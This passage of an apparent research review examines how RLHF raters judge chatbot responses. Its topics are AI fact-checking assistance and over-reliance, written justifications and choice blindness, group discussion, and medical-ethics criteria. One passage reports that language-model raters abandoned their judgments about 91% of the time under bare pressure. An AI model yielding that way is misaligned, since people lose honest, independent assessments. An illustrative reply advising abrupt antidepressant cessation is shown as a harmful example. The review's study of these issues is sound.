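| 95% on half the sentences, 55% on the other half | 80% | 92% |
| 90% on four-fifths of the sentences, 15% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, half the sentences are easy and half are hard. Voting adds little on the easy half because a single rater is nearly always right. It also adds little on the hard half, where each rater is barely better than chance, so the majority of five is still often wrong. More raters would help, but slowly and at great expense.

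In the bottom row, most raters make the same mistake on a fifth of the sentences. For example, they might think pasteurised honey is safe for infants. Voting lowers accuracy on these sentences from 15% with a single rater to about 3% with a majority of five, because the mistaken raters outvote the few who know the answer. Showing the five raters a reliable page on infant botulism might help, but hiring 96 more raters would not.

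A developer can find out which of these two problems it has by checking the spread of votes on each sentence against gold labels, but not from the accuracy of single raters and of a five-person majority. The scoring may also have lowered DeepMind's figure, because Jain and colleagues counted tied votes as "inaccurate" and counted a rater who couldn't confidently assess a sentence as wrong.

### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

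Jain and colleagues defined over-reliance as assisted raters doing worse than unassisted raters on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. Raters under-relied on the AI if they still gave the wrong label when its verdict was right.

To find out which kind of help caused over-reliance, the team divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unassisted. The other nine saw different selections from the AI's output, such as its search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict or stated confidence. One of the nine saw a "debate", which paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with another that it was not.

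On the 280 hard sentences, the AI's verdict was right about 169 times and wrong about 111 times.

| What raters saw | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

I calculated the 45% from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdicts improved most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did considerably worse than people working without it. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters still relied on the AI too much when this display included its confidence, as did raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

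The team had tried to prevent this over-reliance. Every version of the assistant warned that it could mislead, and the instructions told raters to use its information only as far as they thought it valid. The team also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached 80% accuracy. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on it.

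Quoted evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, probably because raters still had to reach their own conclusion. For example, an AI checking the claim that pasteurised honey is safe for babies might find one page advising against any honey before the first birthday and another explaining that heat kills bacteria, and wrongly conclude that the claim is accurate. A rater who sees only the two quotations could notice the conflict, but one who also sees the verdict "accurate" may accept it without checking further.

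This example also shows a limitation of the measure, which the researchers acknowledge. They counted the assistant as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if the evidence it had found was sound. Raters who used its quotations to reach the right answer would therefore seem to have judged independently of a mistaken AI, even though they had relied on its research.

Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, and raters who received them scored 68.7%. Debate also avoided over-reliance, but raters who used it scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group. They had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest version, and some may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues also note that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

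The six-point gain from evidence is promising but needs to be replicated. Its p-value was 0.023, meaning that if evidence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the study compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to have an effect by chance. A standard correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.006. The harm from the AI's reasoning and verdicts is much better established, with p-values below 0.001.

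The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence would raise accuracy only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on 60.5% of these sentences because the researchers chose the ones it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues found that some of the more directive forms of assistance did better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI working alone did even better on those sentences.

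### How the benefit changed with practice

The combined system's 91.3% came from a further round in which the team showed evidence to every rater and collected more ratings per sentence. On the 280 hard sentences, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. The team compared the combined result with the 89.3% it had achieved using the unassisted ratings from the first round. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so many of the assisted raters probably had more practice, which may explain some of the two-point difference.

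A third wave of experiments supports this explanation. The team invited the same pool of raters back and ran groups with and without assistance at the same time. Individual unassisted raters were now right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Some of them had done fact-checking for other teams in the meantime. The combined system now did about equally well with unassisted raters (90.3%) and evidence-assisted ones (90.5%).

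Seeing the AI's verdicts now made these practised raters less accurate. On the hard sentences, single raters who saw its reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, against 74.1% for those who worked without it. The raters had improved while the AI had stayed the same, so following it was now more likely to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one.

Assistance that suits new raters may therefore not suit the same people a few months later. Developers should keep a small unassisted group alongside the assisted ones. Without one, DeepMind could have mistaken its raters' growing skill for a continuing benefit from its assistant.

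The gains are also smaller across the whole dataset. A six-point improvement on 280 sentences amounts to about 17 more correct judgements, or 0.9% of the 1,918 in the dataset. That may still be worthwhile, because the improvement is on the sentences where the AI rater is least reliable.

### The cost in time and the choice of sources

Every form of assistance made raters slower. Search results alone slowed them most without clearly improving accuracy, and raters also took much longer with quoted evidence than with no assistance. In the round that produced the 91.3% figure, raters judged 14.8 sentences per hour, or about one every four minutes.

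RLHF raters usually compare whole responses, which may contain dozens of claims. If each of two responses has ten factual sentences, checking them all at DeepMind's rate would take about 80 minutes. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for one answer. A developer can reduce this time by having raters check only the claims that differ between the two responses, or by sending them only cases where an AI rater has low confidence. In DeepMind's experiment, the second approach left people with 15% of the sentences to check. Developers also need to pay raters for the time they spend checking, rather than by the task.

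More time with a source helps little if the source is bad. DeepMind's team checked by computer that every quotation in the assistant's evidence appeared word for word in a search result. This rules out invented quotations, but an accurate quotation can still mislead. For example, a reputable page about milk could say "Pasteurising kills harmful bacteria", and a rater could easily mistake that for support for giving honey to a baby. The assistant warned raters that its evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant, but they could see only what it had selected unless they opened the search results or the pages themselves.

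Giving raters the same evidence can also lead them to make the same mistake, which a majority vote cannot correct. If five raters search separately and some rely on a bad page, the others may outvote them. If all five read the same three quotations and the crucial one is missing, they are more likely to all be wrong. Developers could reduce this risk by giving raters different sets of evidence, or by asking one of the five to look for evidence against the answer that seems right. The DeepMind experiment did not include either measure.

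Neither 2025 experiment isolates the effect of telling raters to consult scholarly literature. Skywork's protocol required a search engine for fact-checking, and DeepMind's assistant searched the web for reputable pages. Restricting raters to scholarly literature might not be safer, even for medical questions. A systematic review, which combines the results of many studies, is usually more reliable than a random health website, but a lay rater may misread it or spend half an hour finding the relevant sentence. A public health agency's page might give the same answer in a minute.

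A fair test would give all raters the same pairs and the same time limit. One group would consult scholarly literature, another would search the open web and a third would receive no instruction about sources. The time limit would keep the scholarly group from doing better only because it worked longer.

### Questions that sources can and cannot settle

Raters can check a source to find out whether pasteurising kills botulism spores, but they need judgment to decide how the chatbot should speak to the worried parent. Suppose two new responses both correctly advise against honey. One describes the paralysis that botulism can cause, and the other says only that honey isn't safe before the first birthday and suggests calling a doctor if the cough gets worse. A rater can look up how rare infant botulism is and how quickly a baby needs treatment. Both facts should influence her choice, but she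 still has to weigh a fuller warning against the distress it may cause, and raters who have read the same page can reasonably disagree about that.

Many judgements combine both kinds of question, so a developer should separate them before deciding whether sources have helped. Raters might first use a search engine to identify and mark false claims, then choose the better response with those findings in mind. The developer can score the first answer against gold labels, but can check the second only for whether raters understood the criteria and whether they make the same choice again later. If the developer records only an overall preference, it cannot tell whether a rater who chose the false answer missed the error or noticed it but thought the answer's warmth mattered more.

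Skywork's item-specific guidance partly makes this distinction by marking how objective and controversial each choice is, and its compulsory search applies only to fact-checking. DeepMind avoided the problem by testing single factual sentences. Jain and colleagues point out that gold labels may be unavailable for moral questions, and argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. Their results therefore support giving raters evidence for factual claims, but don't show whether reading improves judgements about values.

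Developers could read the sources themselves and write rules for raters based on what they learn, as some designers of ethical criteria have done. Each rater then doesn't have to repeat the research, but the developers decide how to weigh the values, and a rater who follows the rules may no longer be reporting her own preferences.

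## Experiments that ask raters to justify or discuss their choices

A rater in a hurry may still pick the reassuring answer about honey, even if she has just read that botulism spores survive pasteurising. A developer could make this less likely by requiring her to justify her choice. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking a button, so it may slow her down enough to notice the problem. It also makes her accountable, because she knows someone may read it. Other people can then check her reasoning. If she writes "B is more comforting", a supervisor can see that she may not have considered whether B was true.

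All of this assumes that the written reason reflects why the rater made the choice. People often choose first and come up with a reason only when asked. A rater who liked response B's warm tone might write that B was "more informative" and sincerely believe it. The developer would then be paying for explanations that make careless choices look well reasoned.

### Copying a passage to support a judgement

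The best evidence that justifications help comes from research on search engines. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In the standard version, workers only judged each page on a four-point scale. In another version, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Both versions paid five cents per judgement.

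For each version, the researchers collected five judgements of each of 700 pages and compared them with gold labels from TREC, a programme of search-engine tests organised by the US standards institute NIST. They ignored the copied passages when scoring the judgements, so the table shows the effect of having to supply a passage.

| | Judgement only | Judgement and copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker, two categories | 65% | 80% |
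| Accuracy of one worker, three categories | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined, two categories | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined, three categories | 75% | 84% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa), two categories | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per judgement, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Both agreement and accuracy rose, which is more reassuring than a rise in agreement alone. The extra two seconds apply only to the roughly 8% of workers who completed at least 20 tasks. Even these workers took noticeably longer over their first few passages than over their first few plain judgements. A developer with a stable group of raters could therefore expect a small increase in rating time, while one that constantly recruits new raters should expect a larger increase.

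Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) re-examined the same experiment in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* to check whether the passage version had simply attracted more experienced workers. In the 43% of the data that they still had, experienced workers supplied 75% of the judgements in the standard version and 78% in the passage version. Inexperienced workers' accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% and experienced workers' from 63% to 78.5%, so experience does not explain the gain. Both versions paid the same, so workers who expected the passage version to take longer could avoid it or give up. This may have left a more conscientious group, which might explain some of the gain, and the researchers could not rule this out.

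Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. TREC had judged 54% of the pages relevant, so chance agreement with its labels cannot exceed 54%. An accuracy of 86% therefore implies a Cohen's kappa of at least about 0.70, but the paper reports 0.59. Since the passage version did better on every measure, the direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is less certain.

Copying a passage is also a narrower task than explaining a choice. The worker has to find evidence on the page, and this may have helped more than any reflection on her reasons. Kutlu and colleagues preferred copied passages because software can confirm that the words appear on the page, whereas free-form explanations are hard to check and often unhelpful. However, a rater can't show that something is missing by copying a passage. She can copy a sentence about adopting dogs to show that a page is relevant,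 but no single sentence can prove that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Similarly, she can copy B's false claim about pasteurised honey, but she has nothing to copy if a response fails to mention the baby's age.

### Using the reasons to check the judgement

McDonnell and colleagues also tested whether other people could use the passages. One worker gave a judgement and a passage. Later workers saw both, then confirmed or changed the judgement and explained why. In one case, the first worker had marked a page "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage inviting readers to adopt a dog, and a later worker realised the judgement was a slip.

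One judgement and one review together were right 85% of the time, about as often as five independent judgements without passages. One judgement and four reviews were right 96% of the time, compared with 92% for five independent workers who each supplied a passage. But the researchers did not test reviewers who saw the first judgement without its passage, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the passage and how much from having a second person review someone else's work.

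Filtering judgements automatically by the passages workers copied gave mixed results. The researchers suspected that accurate workers would copy similar sentences, so they discarded judgements whose passages had little in common with other workers' passages. This raised the accuracy of the combined judgements from 92% to 96%. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, later collected about 25,000 judgements with the same basic design, but the filter lowered accuracy in that data. An unusual passage may come from a careless worker, but it may also come from the only worker who read to the end of the page.

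### Explaining a choice the rater did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters' explanations match their choices. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's preference data. After ten of these choices, a new page showed them one response, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

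This technique, known as choice blindness, comes from a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. People caught only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu's raters caught 9% of 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters reported none.

In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose a response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

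However, such clear cases of invented reasons were a minority. Wu had language models sort the 200 justifications by which response they described, and the sorting was then checked by hand.

| What the rater wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The response shown was not the one selected | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the response originally selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the rejected response now on the screen | 42 | 21% |
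| Something too vague to match with either response | 71 | 35.5% |

Raters whose reasons fitted their original choice may have written from memory without rereading the page. Others may have noticed the swap and assumed the website had a fault. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater wrote that the wrong response was on the screen, so the 91% undetected figure includes people who noticed but did not object. Nine raters who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

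The set-up also made swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one response, while professional rating software often keeps both on the screen. The two responses could be very similar, since Wu's minimum difference was about a tenth of the text, so some raters probably had little preference to remember. The 9% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a professional rater would miss a recording error.

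The experiment shows that raters can give detailed, sincere justifications for choices they never made. A supervisor who reads such a justification next to the response the rater didn't choose may find it convincing. Developers therefore can't treat a good explanation as proof that the rater had those reasons in mind when choosing.

But the same results also partly support asking for justifications. In 87 of the 200 cases, the rater either reported the swap or gave reasons that fitted the other response. A careful reviewer could have spotted a possible error in many of these cases, but not from the label alone.

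Defending a choice they did not make may also change what people prefer. Wu describes earlier experiments in which people who had been led to justify picking a face they had not chosen later favoured that face. In another experiment, reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. Wu did not test whether raters change their later choices in this way.

All of Wu's raters gave their reasons after choosing, and there was no comparison group that gave reasons first or gave none, so the experiment cannot show whether requiring justifications makes choices better or worse. It also provides little evidence about criteria that raters apply before they choose. For example, a rater might first have to record whether each response is safe for a nine-month-old, mark B as unsafe and then select A. If a software fault records B as the choice, the conflict with the safety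 rating will be visible in the data. Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before choosing, but did not test this.

### Giving reasons before a judgement

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler examined how giving reasons before making a judgement affects the judgement. They asked students to taste and rate several brands of strawberry jam, then compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who simply tasted and rated.

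In a second study, students chose among college courses. Some were asked to analyse their reasons, and others to consider every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students given neither instruction. Developers who ask raters to work through a list of criteria risk a similar effect, because that task resembles the second instruction.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people do not fully know why they like something. When they have to give reasons, they settle on ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit. Suppose a rater compares two responses that both advise against honey and finds one kinder, though she can't say why. If she must justify her choice, she may pick the other, longer one because "it gives more detail" is an easy reason to write.

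A reason for a factual judgement can be checked more easily than a reason for liking a jam. A rater who writes "pasteurising does not destroy the spores" has given a reason that she or someone else can look up, and McDonnell's workers had the evidence in front of them. Giving reasons may help when the evidence is on the page and mislead when people have to guess why they like something, which would explain both sets of results. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of judgement directly. Until one does, a developer has more reason to require justifications for factual claims than for tone.

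### When accountability helps

The effect of asking raters to justify their choices depends on who will read their reasons and when raters learn that they will have to give them. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the evidence on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their judgement.

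People tend to move towards the view of those they must explain themselves to, if they know what that view is. If they have already committed to an answer when they learn that they must explain it, they tend to look for arguments in its favour. Wu's raters knew they might have to explain a choice, because half of their choices led to a justification page, but they did not know that anyone with relevant knowledge would question them about it.

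Annotation programmes that screen or pay raters by their agreement with an expert fall short of these conditions, because a rater who has learned what the expert usually prefers can write a justification to match. A developer can reduce this risk by telling raters in advance that an informed reviewer will ask how they reached some of their judgements, without revealing which answers the reviewer prefers.

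### Writing reasons and reading other people's

A rater may learn a fact or rule she had missed by reading another rater's reason for a choice, but she learns nothing new from writing her own for a reviewer unless someone replies.

Kutlu and colleagues report that in a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues, asking workers for free-form justifications did not by itself raise accuracy. In the full procedure, workers also read the explanations of people who disagreed with them. *Working in Pairs* (2018) cites this study as one of the studies in which workers labelled more accurately after seeing alternative answers and the arguments for them.

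*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) measured accuracy at both stages. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it stated that a particular person had lived in a particular place. Some of the guidelines were not obvious. For example, holding national office in a country counted as having lived there, but working in a city did not.

One group of 51 workers only answered the questions. A second group of 116 workers answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and then decided whether to change their answer.

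| Group and stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answered only | 59% |
| Wrote justifications and read opposing arguments, first answer | 66% |
| The same group, final answer | 71% |

Drapeau and colleagues suggest that having to justify answers caused some of the seven-point difference in first answers. Workers who had to justify their answers gave each first answer before writing the justification, but knowing that they would have to give reasons may have made them more careful. Reading opposing arguments on earlier questions could also have taught them the rules. Drapeau and colleagues also could not rule out that different kinds of people had completed the two versions. The five-point rise from first to final answers has a clearer cause, because the same people answered the same questions before and after reading an opposing argument.

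Another problem is that all 20 sentences the researchers selected for their experiments stated that the person had lived in the place, so "yes" was always the correct answer. Anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have looked like improved judgement. A better test would have mixed true and false claims.

Arguments also misled people. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers switched away from a correct answer after a bad argument as switched to one after a good argument. The team therefore looked for workers who responded well to arguments, and found that those who wrote more complex justifications did better. Their first answers were no more accurate than other workers', but 78% of their final answers were correct. The team picked out this group after the experiment, and admits that selecting people by their writing may not work for other tasks.

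Workers took a median of 25 minutes to answer 20 sentences when they also read arguments, against 15 minutes when they only answered. A developer could spend the same money on more independent answers. When Drapeau and colleagues simulated this choice, the best method of combining independent answers levelled off at about 64% after three or four workers per question. MicroTalk, restricted to the selected workers, reached 84%. Extra votes hardly helped because most workers misapplied the same rule, as in the earlier example where most raters think pasteurised honey is safe. An argument can correct a shared mistake like this if at least one person knows the rule and can explain it.

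Workers were no more accurate when the team showed them arguments for both answers before they decided. An AI debate did not help Google DeepMind's raters either. Workers may pay more attention to an objection after they have committed to an answer than to opposing arguments they read before forming a view, though neither study tested this explanation.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) let workers reply to each other in real time. It raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of question about sentences, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that allowed less interaction. On questions based on the word game Codenames, which have many possible answers, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Workers who reply live can address the other person's actual misunderstanding instead of having to guess at it, as they must when writing an argument to be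 stored.

### Which disagreements discussion resolves

These experiments assume that each question has one correct answer, but many comparisons of chatbot responses don't have one. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) compared discussion in two tasks, one with fairly clear rules and one without. Some workers judged whether sentences stated a relation between a person and a place, as in MicroTalk. Others judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, without a formal definition of sarcasm.

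For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 316 people, who first judged the texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed its cases in writing, under pseudonyms, in two rounds. Members then voted privately for one of the two labels or for "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if every remaining member chose the same label.

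Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members blamed the disagreement on subjectivity, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high when everyone in the group called it subjective as when nobody did. The same comparison gave slightly less than a quarter for a vague definition and for contradictory evidence.

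However, workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so they may have called a case subjective partly because their group had failed to agree on it.

Groups showed no statistically clear difference between the sarcasm and relations tasks in whether they reached agreement. Workers' comments still suggest why a definition can help. Some workers judging relations said they found the answer by going back to the definition, while some judging sarcasm complained that they had nothing similar to consult. Groups also settled cases by giving examples or pointing to a detail that someone had missed.

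The reason raters disagree therefore matters more to a developer than the disagreement itself. If one rater has missed that the baby is nine months old, discussion can quickly correct the mistake. If two raters read "helpful" differently, making them argue until one gives in would hide the gap in the instructions. If both understand the question but prefer different tones, the developer may want to keep both answers.

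### Persuasion or pressure to conform

Even on factual questions, unanimity after a discussion doesn't show that the best argument won. Suppose three raters split two to one on 100 pairs, and the majority is right on 60 of them. If the dissenter always gives in, the group will label 60 pairs correctly, the same as if the raters had voted without talking. If the group instead follows whoever has the best evidence, it might label 85 correctly. The raters end up in full agreement either way, and the additional correct labels can come only from the 40 pairs where the majority began with the wrong answer.

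Schaekermann and colleagues took several steps to limit pressure to agree. Members used pseudonyms and discussed cases in writing, which made it harder to defer to someone's status or tone of voice, and they did not see one another's final votes until everyone had voted. They could also call a case "irresolvable" rather than give in to the others. But the researchers paid a 50-cent bonus for each disputed case in which every member voted for the expert's answer. A single dissenting vote would have lost the whole group its bonus, so workers had a financial reason to agree.

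Two other findings are hard to interpret. Groups in which members wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree than groups in which one person wrote much more than another. One member may have persisted until the others gave in, or some groups may have agreed before everyone needed to write much. Cases with two people against one were also less likely to end in agreement than cases that were one against one because a member had dropped out. If majority pressure were the main influence, one might expect the opposite, but three people also have more opportunities to disagree than two.

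Drapeau and colleagues give a more direct warning about persuasion. On five sentences, some workers read opposing arguments by other workers, and some read better-written arguments by the researchers. The researchers' arguments changed people's answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be in the right direction. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

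AI raters give in to pressure easily. Wu told language models from 2024 and 2025 that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, but gave no reason. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. An AI rater in a discussion with people will therefore probably adopt their view, so its agreement shouldn't count as independent support.

To separate persuasion from pressure, researchers can compare raters who look at a pair again with no new information, raters who learn only that others disagree, and raters who also read the others' reasons. Schaekermann and colleagues ran the first two conditions and one with full discussion. They concluded that discussion can raise accuracy and that the verbal exchange is important. But only 24 people took part in the first condition and 26 in the second, too few for a precise comparison.

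The same design would suit pairs of chatbot responses to factual questions, as long as some of the arguments favour the wrong answer. Researchers should keep each rater's first choice to count how many raters moved towards the gold label and how many moved away from it.

For pairs that depend on taste, researchers could ask each rater about the same pair again in private a week later. If she returns to her original choice, she probably gave in to the group without being persuaded. If she keeps the new one, the reasons may have convinced her, though the choice-blindness experiments suggest that she may instead have come to prefer it because she had to defend it.

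## Beneficence and non-maleficence as rating criteria

When Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to settle disagreements about sarcasm, some complained that they had no definition to refer to. Raters who must choose the "better" of two chatbot responses have the same problem. A possible definition comes from medical ethics. Doctors learn to weigh beneficence against non-maleficence, and a developer could ask raters to do the same for each response.

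The evidence in this section comes from raters who used related criteria, such as "helpful" and "harmless", and from doctors and language models that answered questions about ethical dilemmas. None of the studies randomly assigned preference raters to use beneficence and non-maleficence as criteria.

### Four principles without a ranking

The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979:

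- Respect for autonomy means letting people make informed decisions about their own care, including decisions to refuse it.
- Beneficence means acting in the person's interest.
- Non-maleficence means not causing avoidable harm.
- Justice means treating people fairly and sharing out care fairly.

Each principle is a *prima facie* duty, which binds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a given case. A surgeon harms a patient by cutting her open, but the benefit of removing an inflamed appendix outweighs that harm. If the patient understands the danger and still refuses the operation, respect for her autonomy will usually outweigh the benefit. The outweighed duty still has force, so the surgeon should make the smallest incision that will do, and the doctor whose patient refuses should still treat her pain and let her change her mind.

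The framework deliberately does not rank the four principles, as Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990) that principles without a rule for settling conflicts are only a checklist of things to think about. Two doctors can apply the same four principles to the same patient, reach opposite decisions, and both claim that the framework supports them.

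Defenders can reply that any fixed ranking of the principles would give absurd results. Surgeons could never operate if non-maleficence always came first, and a doctor might have to supply any drug a patient asked for if autonomy did. But the lack of a ranking is a more serious problem for raters than for doctors. A doctor can question the patient and has to answer for the decision later, while a rater sees a few lines of text from a stranger and may have only a few minutes. Raters therefore need more help with conflicts between principles than a list of principles gives them.

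### Where "helpful" and "harmless" differ from the principles

Developers more often ask raters which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. These criteria lead to different ratings than beneficence and non-maleficence do, even though the terms sound similar in meaning.

"Helpful" usually refers to the user's request, while beneficence refers to the user's welfare. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), raters scored helpfulness by accuracy, amount of information and how well the response followed the instruction. In the paper's illustration of the task, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. The response that starts to explain is more helpful, and the refusal is safer. This works as long as a separate rating picks up the danger, but the more helpful response is not beneficent. In a less extreme case, a man who has gambled away his rent might ask where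 he can borrow money tonight to win it back. An accurate list of lenders would answer his question but probably leave him worse off.

"Harmless" usually describes the content of a response, such as an insult or instructions for a crime, while non-maleficence concerns what happens to people as a result. Ji and colleagues' raters checked each response against 19 categories of harm and rated the severity of unsafe responses on three levels. The levels depend largely on how many people are affected. Under "physical harm", an injury to one person is moderate even if it is fatal, and only large-scale injuries or deaths are severe. This scale may suit a company deciding which dangers to tackle first, but doctors would consider a single patient's death more than moderate harm.

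A refusal can pass a test of harmlessness based on content and still do harm, if the person goes ahead without a warning she would have heeded. Beauchamp and Childress treat preventing harm as part of beneficence and reserve non-maleficence for not inflicting it, so by their definitions a chatbot that fails to warn her has failed in beneficence. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, instead awards points for non-maleficence when a response identifies possible harms, so a refusal without a warning loses those points. Two raters may therefore agree about what is wrong with a refusal and still give it different scores for non-maleficence. The rating instructions should specify which criterion a missing warning counts against.

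Raters who judge responses by beneficence may also impose their own idea of a good life on the user, a risk that the criterion "helpful" mostly avoids. In medicine, the principle of respect for autonomy guards against this by protecting the patient's right to decide. A developer that borrowed only beneficence and non-maleficence would leave out that protection for users.

### A patient who wants to stop her medication

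Suppose a woman has taken an antidepressant every day for two years. She tells a chatbot that she hates the side effects and asks how to stop taking it tomorrow. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea, anxiety and sensations like electric shocks, and the depression may return. Doctors therefore usually lower the dose in steps. A rater compares three responses:

- **Referral:** "I can't advise you on medication. Please keep taking it as prescribed until you have spoken to your doctor."
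- **Explanation:** "Side effects are a good reason to review this drug, but stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety. Doctors usually lower the dose in steps over weeks or months. Talk to your doctor or pharmacist before you change anything, and ask how large the first step should be."
- **Instructions:** "You can leave out tomorrow's tablet and all the ones after it. You may feel dizzy and sick for a while. It's your body and your decision."

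The rater scores each response from 0 to 10 on each principle. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Referral | Explanation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Beneficence | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Respect for autonomy | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Justice | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The referral scores well on non-maleficence because it tells her to keep taking the drug, but it does nothing about the side effects. It scores badly on justice because it is of little use to someone who can't easily see a doctor. The explanation loses points on non-maleficence because she might try to lower the dose on her own.

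To get one overall score, the developer can multiply each score by a weight and add the results.

| Weights | Referral | Explanation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each principle | 4.5 | **7.3** | 5.0 |
| 70% non-maleficence, 10% for each of the others | **7.2** | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 70% autonomy, 10% for each of the others | 3.6 | 7.1 | **8.0** |

If the other three principles share the remaining weight equally, the referral wins when non-maleficence has more than about 61% of the weight, and the instructions win when autonomy has more than about 57%. The explanation wins over a wide range in between, but a developer can't expect every prompt to have such a good compromise among its candidates.

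Raters who weight the criteria identically may still choose differently because they expect different consequences. One rater may think the woman will follow the referral's advice. Another may think she will close the chat in annoyance and stop the drug anyway. If the second rater therefore gives the referral 4 for non-maleficence, which carries 70% of the weight, the referral's total falls from 7.2 to 3.7, below the explanation's. OpenAI dropped its question about "potentially harmful" responses because answering it required this kind of speculation.

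How a rater defines a principle can matter as much as its weight. The instructions get 10 for autonomy because they do exactly what the woman asked. A rater who thinks an autonomous choice must be an informed one would give them a lower score, since they don't mention that she could lower the dose gradually or that her depression might return. If that score were 5, the instructions would rank below the explanation under any set of weights.

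The developer could also set a minimum score for non-maleficence instead of using weights. A minimum of 4 would rule out the instructions, however much autonomy counted. A minimum of 7 would leave only the referral. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and that choice determines how much harm avoidance matters, just as a weight would.

### One overall judgement or two separate ratings

When raters answer a single question, "Which response is better?", they decide for themselves how to weigh beneficence against non-maleficence. This is fast and suits principles whose importance varies from case to case, but it doesn't record the raters' reasons. Raters can also interpret the question differently. Anthropic's lightly instructed raters agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of pairs.

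Dai and colleagues separated the two questions in *Safe RLHF* (2024). Raters choose the more helpful response, separately choose the safer one, and mark whether each response is safe at all. In their study, raters agreed with one another more often on the separate questions than on a single overall choice. The developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a cost model on the safety judgements. The cost model gives harmful responses scores above zero and harmless ones scores below zero. Training then tries to maximise:

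average reward − λ × (average cost − permitted cost)

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the permitted level and falls while it is below. The developer therefore chooses how much harm to allow, and training adjusts the weight on harmlessness to meet that limit. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones.

Ji and colleagues, from the same research group at Peking University, collected 166,800 comparisons with both overall and separate judgements. They trained three small language models on each kind of judgement. The table shows how often each trained model beat the version it started from.

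| Starting model | Helpfulness: overall judgement | Helpfulness: separate ratings | Harmlessness: overall judgement | Harmlessness: separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
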